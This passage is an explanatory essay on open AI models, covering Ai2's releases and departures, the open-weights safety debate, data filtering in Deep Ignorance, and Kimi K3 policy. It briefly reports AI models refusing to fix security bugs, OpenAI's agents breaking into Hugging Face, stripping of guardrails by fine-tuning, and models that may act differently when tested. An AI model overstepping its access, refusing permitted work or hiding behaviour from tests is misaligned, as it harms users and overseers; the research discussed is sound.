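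On the same day, Ai2 released Olmicro, a set of five small language models for this sort of research. They have between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights and share an architecture and training recipe, so that researchers can compare sizes fairly. The release includes checkpoints from throughout training, code, logs, test results and some shorter experiments with the architecture. Ai2 presents it as a successor to Pythia, a similar set of models from 2023 that researchers have used widely but that no longer resembles current models.

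Small models are a sensible choice because more groups can afford to retrain them, but a finding from a model with 2.7 billion weights may not hold in one hundreds of times larger. Having five sizes helps a little, since researchers can see whether an effect grows or fades across that range.

### The departures from Ai2

Leading OLMo researchers left Ai2 in 2026. In March GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that chief executive Ali Farhadi was stepping down to pursue research on the largest models. Bill Hilf, Ai2's board chair, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit" and that the board had to consider whether keeping pace with the technology giants was the best use of charitable money.

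By May GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 employees at Microsoft, including the core of the OLMo team. Six of them co-wrote the OLMoE paper: Farhadi, Hanna Hajishirzi, Luca Soldaini, Dirk Groeneveld, Kyle Lo and Pete Walsh. Soldaini was also first author on the Dolma paper, and Groeneveld on the OLMo paper. They joined Microsoft's Superintelligence team. Farhadi was leading it by August, when he talked to Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, about building the company's own frontier models.

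Ai2 described this as "a small number of departures" and said its mission had not changed. The ten who left, out of a staff of about 200, included many of the people who knew best how to build a fully open language model.

Money seems to have been part of the reason. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that changes in Ai2's funding had played a role in the exits. Ai2's main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under the instructions of Ai2's founder, Paul Allen. The foundation used to give Ai2 an overall annual budget and now considers individual proposals. This could make it harder to fund general-purpose models, whose uses are difficult to specify in advance.

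Other funding continues, much of it for particular scientific purposes. The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia are backing a five-year, $152 million project at Ai2 to build open models for scientific research. Noah Smith, another of OLMoE's authors, leads it. Google is giving about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits for an open climate model, according to Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*. Ai2 plans to release that model's training code too.

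Ai2 is also still working on language models. In October it presented new research on them at a conference in San Francisco, including a model called Olmo Hybrid, and Olmicro followed in November. But $152 million over five years is about $30 million a year, while the companies Hilf was comparing Ai2 with spend billions. On that budget Ai2 can probably keep releasing small and medium-sized models for researchers, but it is unlikely to produce a fully open rival to the best commercial ones.

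The departures don't affect what Ai2 has already published. Researchers can still download OLMoE's data, code, logs and checkpoints without help from the people who made them. They would find it harder to learn what the files don't explain, such as why the team tried some designs and never considered others.

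## Does full openness make AI safer or more dangerous?

The permanence of a release is also the main safety objection to open models, because a developer who publishes something dangerous can't take it back. Most of this dispute is about weights, but Muennighoff also publishes data and code, which raises the question of whether this increases or reduces the danger.

### Risk in his papers

No statement of Muennighoff's own on regulating open weights has turned up. Several papers he co-signed do discuss misuse.

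BigScience and BigCode relied partly on licences that forbid harmful uses, which may deter a company but are unlikely to stop a criminal. BigCode also trained a separate model to find personal details in StarCoder's training data, and masked what it found. The model detected names and email addresses well but was less reliable with passwords and keys. The OLMo team chose a licence without use restrictions. In their ethics statement, they acknowledged that people might use OLMo to cause harm, but noted that comparable models were already available on permissive terms, so a stricter licence would not have removed the risk.

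The most explicit safety work is in *Aurora-M*. Nakamura, Mishra and colleagues (2024) took a 15-billion-parameter version of StarCoder and trained it on another 435 billion tokens of code and text in several languages. They also fine-tuned it on 5,000 pairs of instructions and safe answers covering cyber-attacks, weapons, illegal acts and other concerns from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Four volunteers scored answers from before and after the safety tuning, giving −2 for a harmful answer, 1 for a harmless but unhelpful one and 2 for a harmless and helpful one. The tuned model scored considerably higher and also became safer in languages the team had not focused on, such as German.

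Nakamura and colleagues admit that wider access might increase the number of malicious users, but they believe that "the general benefit far outweighs the potential misuse". This is a judgement rather than something they measured, and it is weak evidence of Muennighoff's own view because he is nineteenth of 45 authors. The volunteers' scores don't show how long the improvement would last if someone tried to remove it.

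### The case for restraint

A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for dangerous requests, ban users and switch the model off. It can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights.

Safety training offers little protection after that. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can undo existing methods of making models resist tampering. Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced models with the developers' guardrails deliberately removed, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe*.

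Some of the harm from open models is already happening. The Internet Watch Foundation has observed that offenders favour open models for generating images of child sexual abuse because the models run offline, where nobody can moderate them. Stephen Casper, who co-led *Deep Ignorance*, cites the foundation in his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*.

The danger also grows with capability. In a 2023 paper, the policy researcher Elizabeth Seger weighed the risks and benefits of open-sourcing highly capable models and looked for other ways to get the benefits. The main question in Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, an interview about the paper, is when the harms of releasing a model would seriously outweigh the benefits, and whether anyone could foresee that point.

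Some people think cybersecurity has now reached it. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China wrote that an American developer had tested the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu in September. The model could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier, according to the committees. They also describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks, where the attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

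Many people who make this case do not ask for a ban. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which developers release weights more openly as they demonstrate safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that his company never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", as SiliconANGLE reported. His position does not settle who would decide which capabilities are dangerous.

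### The case for release

The attacker in the Korean break-ins used an open model, but might have succeeded without one. Supporters of release therefore ask about marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people could already do. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues set out a way to assess it in 2024, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which Kapoor explains in TWIML AI's *Assessing the Risks of Open AI Models with Sayash Kapoor*. They concluded that the research was too limited to establish how much open models added to threats such as cyber-attacks and bioweapons. The evidence is much stronger for abusive images, because being able to run a model offline directly helps the offender.

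Open models also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used GLM 5.2, an open model from Zhipu, in its response, according to ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026). David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, said another Chinese model, Kimi K3, had fixed 15 security bugs that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Fable refused to work on. Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* quotes the security expert Alex Stamos replying that the government's own alarm about AI had forced companies to make their models so cautious.

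Researchers who have the weights can look inside a model, alter it and publish what they find without a company's permission. In a post quoted by the newsletter Big Technology, Carnegie Mellon professor Aran Nayebi called open weights the "only" viable path to a science of intelligence. That is too strong, since companies can study their own closed models, but outsiders can't check those studies properly.

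Finally, open models spread power more widely. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander compares people who own their AI to free yeomen and people who rent it to corporate serfs. Microsoft (2026) and more than a hundred other companies signed an open letter calling for wider access, more competition and more control for Americans over the technology they use. Many signatories would gain commercially, including Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft, which sells them cloud computing.

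### What data and code add

Most of these arguments are about weights alone, but data and code matter more for building lasting safeguards. BigCode's masking of personal details is a simple example, because a model can't repeat a password that was never in its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the same approach would work for dangerous knowledge.

They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. Most of the text came from DCLM, the web collection that also supplied most of OLMoE's. A filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest version dropped all of them, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version added a small classifier in the final stage to check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Running the classifier took less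 than 1% as much computation as training.

The team measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, so the team removed questions that models could guess from the options. In another test, the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance in unrelated subjects did not decline.

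The team then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on biology text. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Even training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly broke one of the best earlier safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

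O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and that no defence they tried withstood this combined with further training. They also say that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, and that a determined attacker's main difficulty may be getting good data. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. Filtering seems to work for precise facts but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can pick up from many kinds of text. The models were small and tested only on knowledge, so the results don't show whether filtering would hold back a much more capable model that can search the web and reason about what it finds.

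The study is nonetheless good evidence for publishing data and code, because the team relied on a public dataset, the published design of the Pythia models and the evaluation harness that Muennighoff co-wrote. Several leading developers had also said they filtered their training text for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result, so outsiders have to trust them.

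Published data could also help address a concern in the House report that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. With the data and code, outsiders could look for the cause, but they would have to trust that the developer really used the published data, or pay to rerun the training.

The same files help people who want to make a model more dangerous. A group with enough chips could put back whatever the developer had filtered out and train the model again. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but, "in an abundance of caution", withheld their "dataset of filtered pretraining data". If that dataset contains the documents that the filter removed, releasing it would make the safeguard easier to undo. A developer could withhold such a collection and still release a fully open model, because the model never trained on it.

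Most attackers who have a model's weights probably gain little from its data and code, because altering public weights, as was done for s1, costs far less than training a model from scratch. So for small models, publishing the data and code probably helps defenders more than attackers. This is less clear for the most capable models. Alexander is somewhat reassured that open weights let people use a model but not become a frontier laboratory, but a complete recipe would bring a well-funded group closer to becoming one.

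### From research models to Kimi K3

Before releasing two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biological threats, with web browsing, and at hacking challenges. The altered model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the company's "High" danger level in both areas. The altered model might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available from open models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open model already matched or nearly matched the larger gpt-oss model on most of the biology tests.

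This is a much better basis for a release than Aurora-M's general statement, because the team tested an altered model, and few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. But OpenAI was judging its own product. Comparisons with other open models also become less reassuring if every developer makes them, because each release can add only a little danger to the one before while the total keeps growing. OpenAI's comparison with a fixed danger level avoids this problem if the level is set correctly.

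Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 eleven months later, on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as OLMoE or the *Deep Ignorance* models. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, Moonshot published the weights, a technical report and parts of its infrastructure. The list does not include training data, so K3 is not fully open.

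In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert, who used to work on Ai2's Olmo models, called K3 clearly the strongest open model so far. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more cautious in *On Kimi K3* and thought it did better on benchmarks than in practical use. Their estimates of how far open models trail closed ones differ accordingly.

| Source | Date | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |
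| Interconnects | July 2026 | 3 to 5 months |
| Mowshowitz | July 2026 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Astral Codex Ten | August 2026 | About 6 months |

These figures are rough, and the gap varies by skill. A joint British and American government evaluation in July found K3 significantly weaker at cyber tasks than other frontier models. The House committees write that a safe six-month lead can no longer be assumed in cybersecurity. But in their own example, Zhipu's model took about five months to match Mythos Preview, and the more important change is that a five-month-old model can now be dangerous.

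Lambert considers the gap a natural buffer. While only closed models have a new ability, their developers can restrict it and everyone else can fix the weaknesses it exposes. He thinks releasing Mythos openly in July would have done relatively little harm, but he wouldn't want a model alone at the frontier to have open weights. Full openness at the frontier would shrink the buffer further, because competitors would get the method as well as the model. So the scientific case for openness still applies to large models, but the claim that a release adds little risk needs new evidence for each release.

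Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, objected to open weights on economic grounds. He called them "inherently decelerationist", and Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that he warned a world dominated by them could lead to "full AI communism". Lambert agrees that cheap open models reduce the leading companies' profits and so slow their investment, but he thinks this is good for society because it leaves more time to solve the hard problems and keeps power from concentrating in a few firms. For anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast, the slowdown Ball objects to is a reason to support open weights.

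Alexander expects open weights to become unsustainable eventually but opposes spending political effort on a ban now. He argues that criminals will probably cause smaller disasters before larger ones, and that governments will react quickly to the small ones. He admits that AI might improve too fast for this warning to come in time. A ban passed after the first disaster also couldn't recall the models that people already had, though it could stop new releases.

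### Washington's debate over a ban

American policy was favourable to open models before K3. In July 2024 the Biden administration saw no need to restrict them for the time being, and the Trump administration's plan of July 2025 encouraged their release. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that some Trump officials privately wanted to act against Chinese models. In 2025 they considered adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List (the Commerce Department's trade blacklist), a security advisory, new supply-chain rules and an order making American hosts liable for security breaches. Colleagues who wanted to protect innovation blocked all of these proposals.

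K3 revived the idea. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions for such copying would be "on the table". Kratsios also defended legitimate distillation and open development, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

Senior officials discussed sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. They backed off "for now" after an outcry from Silicon Valley, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta opposed such measures. Christopher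 Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, thought the fight was mostly about money and market power. OpenAI and Google later signed the open letter in favour of open weights, but Anthropic did not, as Masnick (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*.

In August the White House left open models out of its voluntary testing framework for advanced AI. Officials told companies they might add open models later, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. By 18 November the government had not acted on its threat of sanctions over distillation, although Zhipu was already on the Entity List, as the House committees point out. The government was considering a milder rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration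 weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

As part of the House investigation, the committees requested documents from Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. Muennighoff worked on Anysphere's Composer 2 model, which started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

When the committees published their report on 20 November, their chairmen asked President Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources. Reuters covered the appeal in *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, published in The Jerusalem Post. Such access could also help fully open projects, which are short of computing power.
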